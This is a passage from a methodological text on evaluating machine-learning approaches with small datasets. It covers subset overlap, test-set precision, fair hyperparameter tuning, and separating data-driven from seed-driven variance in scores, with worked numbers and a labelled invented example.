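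The sensor study may have a similar problem. Kruzel and Klein cut each recording into windows that overlap by half and then split the windows into training, validation and test sets, but they don't mention keeping each person's windows together. If they didn't, neighbouring windows in different sets would share half a second of the same movement, and the reported accuracies may be a poor measure of how well the networks would recognise a new person's movements.

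### Overlap between subsets

Repeated runs are meant to show how an approach would do on fresh data, but subsets drawn from one pool overlap. Two random subsets of n examples from a pool of P share n²/P examples on average, because each example in one subset has a probability of n/P of appearing in the other. Two subsets of 500 from the pool of 840 share about 298 examples on average.

The runs therefore look more alike than runs on fresh data would. Xu, Zhu and Shao (2022), in *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics*, derive the size of the effect. Their formula applies to any score that depends on a subset:

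variance among subsets of one pool = variance on fresh data − variance of the pool average

The pool average is the average score over every possible subset of size n from that pool. It varies because a different pool of 840 patients would have given a different average, and no amount of resampling from one pool can reveal this. The hidden part is at most n/P of the variance on fresh data. It reaches that limit when each example makes its own separate contribution to the score. Repeated runs therefore reveal at least a share 1 − n/P of the data-driven variance σ_D²:

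| Training size, from a pool of 840 | Examples two random subsets share | Minimum share of σ_D² that the runs reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 88% |
| 200 | 48 | 76% |
| 400 | 190 | 52% |
| 500 | 298 | 40% |
| 800 | 762 | 5% |

At a training size of 840, every subset is the whole pool, so only the seed can change the score. Differences between runs therefore tend to be smallest at the largest training sizes, where they are least trustworthy.

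Adding more subsets does not remove the hidden part of the variance. Suppose σ_D is 1.5 points at a size of 500 and the team averages five subsets. Ignoring seeds and test-set noise, the usual method of dividing the observed variance by five gives a standard error of 0.43 points. In the worst case, the true standard error is 1.23 points, and it would still be 1.16 with a hundred subsets. In a comparison, any effect of the pool that is equal for both approaches cancels out, but the pool may also happen to favour one of them.

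Overlap between subsets also affects part of the evidence on variance peaks, because Zhan and colleagues drew all the subsets of a dataset from one pool. For the robot arm data the pool held 5,735 examples, so two subsets of 500 shared only about 44, and overlap cannot explain the peak there. Two subsets of 2,000 shared about 700. On a synthetic dataset with a pool of 3,500, two subsets of 2,000 shared 57% of their examples. Some of the smooth decline in variance at the largest sizes may therefore come from overlap rather than steadier training.

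The simplest remedy is to keep the largest training size to at most half the pool, here 420, so that at least two subsets fit without overlapping. Xu and colleagues use such subsets to estimate the variance on fresh data without bias. They shuffle the data, cut it into as many separate subsets as will fit, calculate the variance of the scores, and average that variance over many shuffles.

Hoiem and colleagues also avoided overlap within each size. With 400 images per class, they trained 16 networks on separate subsets of 25 per class, eight on 50, four on 100, two on 200 and one on all 400. Spread can't be measured from a single run, so they assumed that the variance follows σ₀² + c/n, where σ₀² is the part due to the seed, and estimated c from all the sizes together. This assumption is sensible for ordinary classifiers but would fail at a peak like the one in the robot arm data. If a team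 has to train on more than half its pool, it can still report the average score, but it should describe the spread as a lower limit.

### The test set

A fixed test set stays the same for every subset, seed and approach, so differences between runs come only from training. However, repeating the runs does not average out the luck of which examples were chosen for it. If the 500 test photographs happen to be easy, every score is too high.

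The alternative is to draw a new test set with each training subset. Viering and Loog describe a version that tests on everything outside the training subset. This uses all the data, but the test set shrinks as the training size grows. With 1,340 photographs, training on 400 leaves 940 for testing, and training on 1,200 leaves 140. The test sets also overlap, so the errors measured on them are not independent, and the spread between runs mixes variance from the training data with noise from the test set.

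Redrawing the test set makes sense when a fixed one would be too small to trust, for example with 300 labelled cases in total, but it cannot make up for a shortage of cases. Beleites and colleagues used repeated cross-validation on datasets of up to 25 cases per class, and for one breast cancer cell line the resulting learning curve did not resemble the true one.

Every example held out for testing is one fewer for training. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, find that the best split depends on the model, the data and how noisy the analyst assumes the outcomes to be, so no fixed ratio such as 80/20 suits every study. *Estimation of Predictive Performance in High-Dimensional Data Settings using Learning Curves* (2022) uses the learning curve to choose the split. Where the curve is nearly flat, moving examples from training to testing lowers accuracy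 only slightly and makes the accuracy estimate more precise.

Leakage occurs when information from the test set influences training. This happens when a patient appears in both sets, and preprocessing is another common cause. If the team rescales its photographs using the average brightness of all 1,340, the test photographs have influenced every network. For a subset of 100, the average should come from those 100 alone. Yan and colleagues found that scaling features before splitting the data significantly changed between 8% and 15% of learning curves. The validation examples also have to come from the training subset. Developers who keep adjusting an approach in response to its learning curve need another untouched set for the final score, which is why Hoiem and colleagues took their test examples from the official training data.

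The size of the test set determines how precisely a team can measure one network. For a true accuracy p and m independent test cases, the binomial distribution gives a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / m)

For 80% accuracy on 500 test examples, the standard error is √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, and halving it takes 2,000 examples. Beleites and colleagues calculated that a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide requires at least 141 test cases when the classifier is right 90% of the time.

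For a result on one class, m is the number of test examples in that class. If 50 of the 500 test photographs are melanomas and the network recognises 80% of them, the standard error is 5.7 points. If patients contribute several photographs each, the precision can be closer to what you would get by using the number of patients as m.

Comparing two approaches on the same test examples reduces the noise in their difference, because most easy cases are easy for both and most hard cases defeat both. Only the cases on which the approaches disagree affect the gap. If b is the share of cases that only A gets right and c the share that only B gets right, the gap is b − c, and its standard error is

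√((b + c − (b − c)²) / m)

Suppose A is right on 82% of the 500 photographs and B on 80%, with b = 6% and c = 4%. The standard error of the gap is 1.4 points. With a separate set of 500 photographs for each approach, it would be 2.5 points, and each set would need about 1,540 photographs to bring it down to 1.4. The benefit of testing both on the same photographs shrinks as the approaches disagree on more cases, and it disappears if their errors are unrelated.

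Copying a competitor's score from a published table loses the benefit of testing both models on the same cases. Beleites and colleagues considered an old classifier that had recognised 75% of 25 test cases and a new one with a true recognition rate of 90%. Even with an almost unlimited test set for the new classifier, a standard test would detect the improvement at most 62% of the time. Rerunning the old classifier on the new test cases avoids this limit.

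### A design for a small study

With 1,340 photographs and about 300 cases at each clinic, a reasonable design is to train on 25, 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 examples. This includes the size the clinics will use and keeps every size below half the pool. Each approach is trained on the same five subsets at each size, with three seeds per subset. The best way to divide runs between subsets and seeds depends on which causes more variation.

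Five nested series of subsets can be chosen to overlap less than random ones do. The team shuffles the 840 photographs once, treats the list as a circle, and starts the five series 168 photographs apart. Each subset is the first n photographs from its series' starting point. Spreading the classes evenly along the list keeps the subsets roughly stratified.

| Training size n | Subsets K | Seeds S | Test examples | Runs per approach | Average examples two subsets share | Minimum share of σ_D² that the runs reveal |
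|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 500 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 5 | 3 | 500 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 500 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 500 | 15 | 16 | 92% |
| 300 | 5 | 3 | 500 | 15 | 66 | 78% |
| 400 | 5 | 3 | 500 | 15 | 148 | 63% |
| All sizes | | | 500, fixed | 90 | | |

The percentages are averages over many possible pools, and an estimate from only five subsets will be rough at any training size. If every run uses the same number of epochs, the 90 runs take about as much compute as 19 runs on the whole pool, not counting tuning. A team without enough compute for this should first drop the sizes furthest from 300.

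## Tuning every approach equally at each training size

The 90 training runs per approach in that design do not include tuning. Every run depends on hyperparameters, which are settings that the optimiser does not learn. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update to limit overfitting. If a team searches for good settings for its own approach but copies the competitor's settings from a paper that used a hundred times more data, its approach may win only because of the search.

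### How an untuned baseline creates false winners

In *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), Brigato, Barz and colleagues measured how much published progress depends on tuning. They re-ran ten specialised methods from 2017 to 2021 alongside an ordinary classifier trained on cross-entropy (another name for the NLL). The five datasets covered everyday objects, birds, skin lesions, satellite images and medieval handwriting. The bird dataset had about 6,000 images of 200 species, and the other four had 500 to 600 training images each.

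Brigato and colleagues gave every method the same base network and, for a given dataset, the same number of tuning trials, either 100 or 250. Each trial tested one combination of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any settings specific to the method, and the search stopped weak trials early. During the search, they trained on about 60% of the training images and scored the trials on the other 40%. They then retrained on all the training images with the chosen settings. They ran three searches per dataset and ten final runs per search.

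With default settings, the ordinary classifier averaged 57.7% accuracy across the five datasets, worse than all ten specialised methods. With tuned settings, it averaged 70.2%, and only Harmonic Networks beat it, with 74.0%. The next best specialised method reached 69.8%.

The original papers had reported much weaker baselines. This table compares their accuracies with the re-run ones:

| Method | Dataset | Published baseline | Published method | Tuned baseline | Re-run method |
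|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | CIFAR-10, 50 images per class | 46.5% | 54.7% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| Harmonic Networks | CIFAR-10, 50 images per class | 52.2% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 58.0% |
| Auxiliary Learning | Birds | 37.2% | 44.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |
| Cosine loss | Birds | 51.9% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 66.9% |

Three of the four published leads become deficits. The papers used different training subsets, and the re-runs used a slightly harder CIFAR-10 test set, but neither difference could plausibly explain a baseline 19 or 29 points better.

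Partial tuning can mislead too. In the original cosine loss experiments, the learning rate was tuned for both methods, but weight decay stayed at a small constant. Brigato and colleagues tried a grid of learning rates and weight decays on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With weight decay fixed, the cosine loss won at six of the eight values. With both settings free, the two losses nearly tied, at 58.2% for the ordinary loss and 57.1% for the cosine loss.

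The benchmark may favour the ordinary classifier slightly, because Brigato and colleagues chose the number of epochs and trials in preliminary experiments with that classifier. Its main result is still convincing, since tuning added 12.5 points and the best specialised method only 3.8 more. An earlier version, *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021), reached much the same conclusion with six datasets and eight methods.

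*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found similar sensitivity when it compared versions of a language-model training dataset by training a small model on each. Slightly increasing the learning rate reversed their ranking, even though both learning rates were close to the best one.

### How often to repeat the search

A team that trains at several sizes can tune once and reuse the settings, tune once at each size, or tune on every training subset.

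In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) predicted dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder from health records with logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and two neural networks, a ResNet and a Transformer. Because the networks took so long to train, the researchers chose their settings on the full training set and reused them for every smaller subset.

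The networks needed far more data than the conventional methods to perform equally well, and the ResNet's scores were unstable on small subsets. John and colleagues acknowledge that the reused settings may explain this instability and may also have affected the Transformer. Their learning curves therefore cannot separate the effect of scarce data from that of unsuitable settings.

Reused weight decay and dropout settings can be too strong or too weak for a small dataset, so a team can't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction. Hernández-García and König (2019), in *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, trained two image networks with weight decay and dropout values that earlier researchers had tuned on full datasets. On a tenth of the data, the networks did clearly better with both switched off. Brigato and colleagues found that on small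 datasets the ordinary classifier needed much more weight decay than usual, up to about 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, predicted which Dutch residents would have a child within three years, using survey answers and, separately, population registers. For the survey learning curve, they tuned gradient-boosted trees once at each training size and applied the settings to all 30 random subsamples of that size. This avoids using settings chosen for a different size. However, all 30 runs depend on one search, so the spread between them leaves out the variation that separate searches would add. If the search used labelled examples from outside a subsample, the score for that subsample also benefits from data not counted in its training size.

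Sivak and colleagues kept the register model's default settings at every training size. The team that built the model had found no meaningful gain from tuning it. When Sivak and colleagues cut the model's training data to the size of the survey, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Default settings that suit four million people may not suit a sample that small, so part of the fall could be due to the lack of retuning.

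Jaxy, Nowé and Libin (2024), in *A systematic analysis of deep learning algorithms in high-dimensional data regimes*, trained networks on recordings of the heart's electrical activity at nine training sizes, with five subsets per size, and ran a separate hyperparameter search on each subset. The number of trials is unclear because the paper describes 100 trials per model on each subset, which would total 4,500 across the 45 subsets, but reports totals of 450 per model for each search method.

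Tuning on every subset best matches the expected performance defined earlier, provided that the search uses only examples from that subset. Eve and colleagues point out that the score then reflects any performance lost by choosing settings on too little validation data, as it should, because a real user would face the same loss.

The costs differ greatly. Here are the numbers of training runs for the skin photograph design, with six sizes, five subsets, three seeds and 50 trials per search:

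| Practice | Searches | Tuning trials | Total runs per approach | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune once, reuse everywhere | 1 | 50 | 140 | Penalises approaches whose best settings change with n |
| Tune once per size | 6 | 300 | 390 | Understates variation between subsets |
| Tune on every subset | 30 | 1,500 | 1,590 | None from reuse |

A sensible compromise is to tune on every subset at the size that matters most, here 300, and once at each of the other sizes. That takes ten searches and 590 runs.

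The team also has to decide whether an equal budget means equal trials or equal compute. Brigato and colleagues gave every method the same number of trials, but the slowest methods took five to seven times as long to train as the baseline. *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Time Series Classification* (2021) instead allowed each deep learning model 100 hours of GPU time per dataset, so slower models got fewer trials. Equal trials suit a team that wants to know how well each approach can perform, and equal compute suits one with limited hardware. Either way, the search should cover all the important settings of every approach, including the baseline.

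### How long to train

Training for a fixed number of epochs gives a model fewer updates when the training set is smaller. With batches of 32, 100 epochs give 400 updates on 100 examples (four per epoch) and 31,300 on 10,000 examples (313 per epoch). A network trained from scratch on 100 examples may do badly because 400 updates are too few, but the learning curve would make it look as if the network needed more data. An approach that starts from pretrained weights often needs fewer updates, so a fixed number of epochs can favour it at small training sizes.

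This may have affected Hernández-García and König's results. They trained one of their networks for 350 epochs in every experiment, which meant about 137,000 updates on the full data but only about 14,000 on a tenth of it. Dropout usually slows training, so some of its apparent harm on small subsets could have come from stopping training too soon.

The alternative is to fix the number of updates. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (Bornschein, Visin and Osindero, 2020) used the same number at every training size, 250,000 for ImageNet. At the smallest ImageNet size, about 2,300 images, the network saw each image roughly 31,000 times. The error rate stayed fairly flat during this long training, but the cross-entropy became much worse because the networks grew overconfident. The paper corrected this with temperature calibration, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out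 examples. A study that fixes the number of updates and reports cross-entropy needs a similar correction, or its small-data scores will mostly reflect overconfidence.

Using the same number of updates at every training size also removes the compute savings from small training sets. If all 90 runs in the skin photograph design get as many updates as the runs on 400 photographs, they take as much compute as 43 runs on the whole pool, instead of 19.

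Choosing the schedule separately for each size avoids both problems but adds another setting to tune. Bornschein and colleagues tested an automatic schedule that lowered the learning rate when the calibrated loss stopped improving and eventually ended the run. With this schedule, training on all 1.28 million ImageNet images took four to seven times as many updates as training on 128,000. For very small datasets, the validation set may be too small to show when to stop. A practical compromise is to set a minimum number of updates for all sizes and double it at the smallest size as a check. If the average score improves by more than the noise between runs, the original schedule was too short.

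Tuning runs can be too short as well. Jaxy and colleagues tuned for 10 epochs and then trained the chosen networks for 100. Short runs tend to favor settings that help networks learn quickly, which may not be the best settings for longer training.

### Validation examples count as data

A study that trains on 50 examples and tunes on a validation set of 1,000 has used 1,050 labelled examples. Its result overstates what is achievable with only 50, because tuning would be less precise, and understates what is achievable with 1,050, because training on most of them would give a better network. The large validation set can also change how the approaches rank, because an approach with many sensitive settings gains more from a precise search than one with few.

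*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) made this argument about methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers were tuning these methods on validation sets much larger than the labelled training set. The paper simulated smaller validation sets by sampling from a large one. Some methods could be told apart when the validation set was as large as the labelled training set, but not when it was a tenth that size. The paper adds the caveat that methods scored on the same validation set may make similar errors, which would make the gap between them easier to measure.

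A small validation set can still be useful for choosing settings, even when it is too small to compare approaches. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) tuned methods on four datasets with limited labels and compute. Validation scores rose substantially during the search, and test scores rose with them. This is possible because good and bad settings usually differ by more than two competing methods do. With 200 validation images and an accuracy of about 55%, the standard error is 3.5 points. A validation set of that size can reveal the 12-point difference between default and tuned settings on 500 CIFAR-10 images, but not a 1-point difference between approaches.

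Small validation sets can make tuning less reliable. In the benchmark, the tuned cosine loss reached only 52.4% on CIFAR-10, about 5 points below the best result in the grid. Brigato and colleagues suggest that either the search missed the best settings or the validation score was a poor guide to them. The grid result is also slightly inflated because it is the best of many test scores.

Papers still handle validation data differently. *DMT* (2020) reduced the usual 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images to 200 and scored each image by the probability the network assigned to the correct class, which reveals smaller differences than accuracy does. Jaxy and colleagues kept the full validation set at every training size, so on their smallest subsets they trained on roughly 175 recordings and tuned on more than 2,000. Eve and colleagues and Bornschein and colleagues count validation examples as part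 of the training size, n.

With a training size of 50, perhaps 40 examples are used for training and 10 for validation, so each validation example is worth 10 percentage points of accuracy. Five-fold cross-validation within the 50 gives a more precise score but takes five times as many training runs. The team can then retrain on all 50 with the chosen settings.

Another option is to use no validation data. *Twin* (Brigato and Mougiakakou, 2024) trains a network with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. If any of the networks reach 99% accuracy on the training data, it picks the one with the smallest weights among them. Otherwise it picks the one with the lowest training loss. Across 37 combinations of dataset and architecture, the chosen settings came within 1.28 percentage points, on average, of the settings that did best on the test set. This is a good result for small datasets,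 but the rule only covers two hyperparameters and cannot choose between architectures, because their weights are not comparable.

### Whether rankings carry over to other sizes

Tuning at every size would be less important if a single size could settle the ranking, and Bornschein and colleagues propose that it often can. They hypothesise that if architecture A beats architecture B on average at one training size, it will also do so on training sets of any other size drawn from the same distribution. This requires both architectures to have a well-tuned optimiser and to be far larger than they need to be to fit the training data perfectly.

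They tested this on MNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters and digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with training sets ranging from a few examples per class to the full datasets. They chose the learning rate separately for each architecture and size, and repeated most comparisons with 30 seeds, or five on ImageNet. No two architectures' curves crossed by more than the uncertainty between runs. The gap between architectures was often larger at intermediate sizes than on the full data, so a smaller training set could rank them more clearly with less computation.

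This evidence is strong for architectures that differ a lot and weaker for similar ones, because learning curves that cross within the uncertainty bands would not count against the hypothesis. Bornschein and colleagues also say they know of no theoretical argument for the hypothesis.

Rankings did reverse in later experiments by Eve and colleagues on tumour images and by Didyk and colleagues on plant photographs. The tumour reversal may not refute the hypothesis, because the networks appear to have shared one set of training settings and one of them, MobileNetV2, is small by design. Jaxy and colleagues did tune each network on each subset. One network led on most subsets but only tied with a simple convolutional network on the smallest, where both scored an AUC of 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.03 respectively.

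Few comparisons of small-data approaches meet both of Bornschein's conditions, and many compare approaches that differ in pretraining or augmentation, which the hypothesis does not cover. Results at another training size are useful for discarding approaches that are far behind, but not for choosing between close ones.

### Comparing pretrained models with models trained from scratch

Outside data should be counted, just as validation data should. A clinic with 300 skin photographs can download a network pretrained on ImageNet. Comparing it with a network trained from scratch on the same 300 photographs is a fair way to find out which option works better for the clinic, but it doesn't show which architecture learns more from 300 examples, because the pretrained network has also used 1.28 million labelled images. A comparison of architectures should start both from weights pretrained on the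 same data or train both from scratch.

Brigato and colleagues excluded pretraining from their benchmark for this reason but tested it separately, using the same tuning procedure. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 75.9% on skin lesions, against 69.7% for the best method trained from scratch. It was 2.2 points ahead on satellite images, although it could use only three of the 13 colour bands, and 2.0 points behind on medieval handwriting. The advantage depends on how closely the new images resemble those in ImageNet, so a team cannot assume that pretraining will help.

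When a comparison uses outside data, the report should give the data's name and size, and state whether it had labels and whether it could have included the test images. Even in CIFAR-10, a single, carefully built collection, about 3.3% of the test images have duplicates in the training set. Web-scale collections are much harder to check, and one could easily include a public set of skin photographs.

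Compute should be reported just as openly, including the pretraining, the tuning trials and the final runs. One method in the benchmark, Distilling Visual Priors, pretrained on the small dataset alone, but for up to 16,000 epochs, while the other methods trained for at most 500. Without that figure, a team that can run only 500 epochs would learn little from the method's score.

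## Separating variation due to the data from variation due to training

After tuning, a team trains each approach with several seeds on each of several subsets, which is enough to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the subsets and how much from the seeds. If most of it comes from the subsets, running ten more seeds on the same 300 photographs will barely make the average score more reliable, but if most of it comes from the seeds, the team doesn't need to collect another 300 photographs just to measure the spread.

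### A model with two variances

Suppose the team trains one approach on K subsets of n photographs, with S seeds on each subset, and tests every network on the same 500 photographs. The score of the network trained on subset k with its s-th seed is

Y_ks = μ + a_k + e_ks

Here μ is the average score over all possible subsets and seeds. The subset effect a_k is the average score on subset k over all possible seeds, minus μ. The seed effect e_ks is the score of one run minus that subset average. The variance of a_k is the data-driven variance σ_D², and the variance of e_ks, averaged over subsets, is the training-driven variance σ_T².

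Seed effects average to zero within every subset, so they are uncorrelated with the subset effects, and the variance of a single run is σ_D² + σ_T². This holds for any network and any shape of distribution. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) derives the same split for training a network with one seed and then making it forget chosen examples with another.

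Every run is tested on the same 500 photographs, so chance in choosing them affects all runs alike, shifting μ but adding to neither variance. If the team instead draws new test photographs with each subset, that chance variation becomes part of a_k. At 72% accuracy, test-set noise on 500 photographs has a variance of up to 4.0 (in squared percentage points), which could obscure a real σ_D² of 2.0.

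### Estimating the two variances

Here are invented accuracies, in percent, for five subsets with four seeds each:

| Subset | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean | Variance within the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 72 | 71 | 69 | 70 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 73 | 72 | 71 | 72 | 72 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 72 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 74 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 73 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 74 | 71 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 2.00 |

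Runs in the same row share a subset, so they differ only because of the seed. The average of the row variances, W, therefore estimates σ_T² directly. Here W is 2.0.

The row means differ for two reasons. The subsets differ, and each mean still contains some luck because it averages only S seeds. Averaging S independent seed effects divides their variance by S, so the variance of the row means, B, has the expected value

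E[B] = σ_D² + σ_T²/S

Subtracting the leftover seed luck gives the estimate of the data-driven variance:

σ_D² ≈ B − W/S

The five means average 72. Their deviations are −2, 0, 2, −1 and 1, and the squares add up to 10. Dividing by K − 1 = 4 gives B = 2.5, so σ_D² is about 2.5 − 2.0/4 = 2.0. In this example, subsets and seeds contribute equally to the variance of a single run, which is 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0, or a standard deviation of 2 points.

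These estimates are rough. If scores are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, the 95% confidence interval for the data's share of the variance runs from 7% to 91%. Twenty runs are enough to show that the subsets matter, but not whether they matter more than the seeds. If the subsets made no difference, the chance of seeing row means this far apart would be just under 1%. More seeds per subset would hardly narrow the confidence interval, because B comes from only five numbers.

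### Dividing a fixed number of runs

The estimate of expected performance is the average of all KS scores. It contains the average of K subset effects and the average of KS seed effects, so its variance is

σ_D²/K + σ_T²/(KS)

More seeds shrink only the second term, while more subsets shrink both. With both variances at 2.0, here are five ways to spend 20 runs:

| Subsets K | Seeds per subset S | Standard error of the average | Typical error of the σ_D² estimate |
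|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.45 | No estimate possible |
| 10 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.05 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.45 | No estimate possible |

The last row describes a common practice, training with many seeds on one fixed training set. A team doing this would see 20 scores with a variance of about 2.0 and calculate a standard error of √(2.0/20) = 0.32. The true standard error is more than four times larger, because every run shares the same subset effect, which adding seeds does not average out.

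Twenty subsets with one seed each give the most precise estimate, whatever the two variances are, as long as a new subset requires no extra resources. With one seed per subset, however, W cannot be calculated, so the team cannot separate the two sources of variation. Separating them requires at least two seeds on at least some subsets. The best balanced design for this is ten subsets with two seeds each, and its standard error is only 0.1 points larger than that of the 20-subset design.

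The standard error can be computed without separating the two sources of variation. With at least two subsets, it is √(B/K), which gives √(2.5/5) = 0.71 for the grid above. Treating the 20 scores as independent would give 0.43. The same calculation works for the gap between two approaches trained on the same subsets, where σ_D² measures how much the gap varies between subsets.

A team can use rough variances from a pilot experiment to estimate how many runs it needs for a given precision. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which trains game-playing agents, uses its variance estimates to find the smallest number of seeds that brings the 95% interval within a target width. For subsets, the corresponding rule is K ≥ 1.96²(σ_D² + σ_T²/S)/h², where h is the desired half-width. An interval of ±1 point requires 16 subsets with one seed each (16 runs), 12 subsets with two seeds each (24 runs), or 10 subsets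 with four seeds each (40 runs). These numbers are slightly too low because the factor 1.96 assumes known variances.

Two practical costs favour more seeds. The first is tuning. If the team runs a new search on every subset, each subset costs c_D before its first final run, and each final run costs c_T. The cheapest way to reach a given precision is then

S = √((σ_T²/σ_D²) × (c_D/c_T))

With equal variances and 50 tuning trials per subset, this gives an optimum of about seven seeds per subset. Compute changes little near the optimum, so the three seeds per subset in the skin photograph design need only about 8% more compute for the same precision, while one seed would need 57% more.

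The second is a small pool. Random subsets of 300 from 840 photographs overlap, so up to 36% of σ_D² stays in the average no matter how many subsets the team uses. In the worst case, the standard error is 0.94 for 20 subsets with one seed and 1.03 for five subsets with four seeds, so using many subsets loses most of its advantage.

The seed effect can also include noise that can be removed with much less computation than it takes to train more networks. Language models often choose their answers partly at random, so the same network can get different scores on the same test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, fine-tuned language models on mathematics and asked each network every test problem four times. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.42 points, and random answering accounted for 86% of the variance across seeds. By their calculation, collecting 16 answers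 per problem instead of four would lower the standard deviation to 0.85 points.

### When the estimate of σ_D² is negative

The estimate B − W/S can be negative, even though a true variance cannot. For example, if the five subset means had been 71.5, 72.0, 72.5, 71.8 and 72.2, with W still at 2.0, then B would be 0.145 and the estimate would be 0.145 − 0.5 = −0.355. Here the subset means happen to lie closer together than we would normally expect from seed variation alone, with four seeds per subset.

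The estimate of σ_D² is often negative in small experiments. With five subsets, four seeds and normally distributed scores, it is negative 56% of the time if the subsets make no difference, 26% of the time if σ_D² is a quarter of σ_T², and 7% of the time if the two are equal. A negative estimate therefore means the experiment could not detect a subset effect, and it is only weak evidence that none exists.

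The usual practice is to report σ_D² as zero and say that the estimate was negative. If the team later averages σ_D² over several training sizes or datasets, it should use the original negative values, since replacing them with zeros pushes the average up. Here, √(B/K) gives a standard error of the mean of 0.17, which is too optimistic. A safer choice is √(W/(KS)), which gives 0.32.

If the estimate is clearly negative at most training sizes, chance is an unlikely explanation. One possible cause is reusing the same list of seeds on every subset, as the last part of this section explains.

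The grid would also show whether unlucky subsets or seeds caused the very bad runs that Zhan and colleagues saw at 500 examples. Their design could not separate the two causes. Ten subsets with five seeds each would take 50 runs, the same number as their design. Bad runs concentrated in one or two rows would suggest that the data caused them, while bad runs scattered over the table would suggest that training did.

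### Test scores vary most when the data change

Bouthillier and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation. They studied the data sample, the initial weights, the order of the examples, dropout and augmentation. They used five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging entailment on RTE, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, varying only that source and keeping the others fixed.

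Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights and the order of the examples each generally caused less than half as much. Across 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods, the choice of hyperparameters caused on average about as much variance as the initial weights.

Bouthillier and colleagues resampled the data by drawing each training set from the full dataset with replacement and the test set from the remaining examples, which meant both sets changed together. The measured spread was close to what the binomial formula for test-set noise predicts, so much of the "data" variance probably came from the test examples and not from some training sets being better than others.

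A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that every trained network is equally good at a two-class problem, with an error rate of 10%. By Jordan's approximation, the variance of the test score across seeds on a fixed test set of m examples is the error rate divided by 2m, or 0.05/m. Redrawing the test set as well gives the full binomial variance, 0.09/m. Training randomness would then appear to cause 56% as much variance as the data, even though the choice of training set made no difference. A figure of less than half for the initial weights alone is not far from this.

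*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) shows the same mixture on a very small scale. It trains models on planning puzzles with only 5 to 10 problems per domain and uses the seed to choose which problems to hold out. Two of its three seeds held out identical problems, and their scores differed by 1.5 points. The third seed held out different problems, and the score moved by 11.0 points. Three runs allow only a rough comparison, but they show that different seeds can produce the same split, so a team that uses one seed for both the split and training should check which examples each seed selects.

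Studies that change the training data but keep the evaluation fixed are better evidence on σ_D². Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites by looking at screenshots. For each of three tasks, they crossed three draws of training data with eight seeds. The draw of data accounted for roughly a fifth of the variance on the two easier tasks and 48% on the hardest. The seed accounted for at most 10%. The rest came from differences between runs with the same data and seed, which belong to σ_T² in the model above.

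Training therefore caused about half the variance on the hardest task and most of it on the others. But the estimate of the data's share is very imprecise, because with only three draws, a 95% interval for a variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times the estimate.

Sahu and Pandey also found that runs on the hardest task seemed to fall into two groups, with about a 30% chance of a failed run. The evidence for two groups is only suggestive (p = 0.07 from ten runs), but it is a good reason to look at the individual scores before summarising them with two variances. If σ_T² comes mostly from a few failed runs, it calls for a different remedy than if it comes from small, even fluctuations.

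### Randomising more sources improves the average

In the same paper, Bouthillier and colleagues test how well a team can estimate expected performance without repeating the hyperparameter search for every run. The ideal method draws new data, runs a new search and trains with a new seed each time. In their experiments, 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours. The faster method runs one search and then trains 100 times with the chosen settings, which took 21 hours, a 51-fold reduction.

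The cheap method is less accurate because its runs have something in common. If a single run has variance σ² and two runs that share some fixed choice have correlation ρ, the average of R runs has variance

σ²/R + ((R − 1)/R) ρσ²

As R grows, the first term shrinks and the second approaches ρσ². For example, with twenty seeds on one subset and σ_D² and σ_T² both equal to 2.0, σ² is 4.0 and ρ is σ_D²/(σ_D² + σ_T²) = 0.5, so the variance of the average is 0.2 + 1.9 = 2.1. Its square root is the 1.45 in the table above.

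Randomising another source makes each run vary more, but it also makes the runs less alike, and ρ usually matters more. Bouthillier and colleagues compared three versions of the cheap method:

| What the cheap method changes between its 100 runs | Ideal repetitions that would be equally precise |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | At most about 2 |
| Data split only | About 2 to 10 |
| Everything except the hyperparameter search | About 2 to 100 |

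The model with two variances explains the first row. Twenty seeds on one subset are equivalent to 4.0/2.1 = 1.9 fully fresh runs, and a thousand seeds would be equivalent to only 2.0. All three versions take the same 21 hours, so randomising everything improves on the common practice of changing only the initial weights without taking longer.

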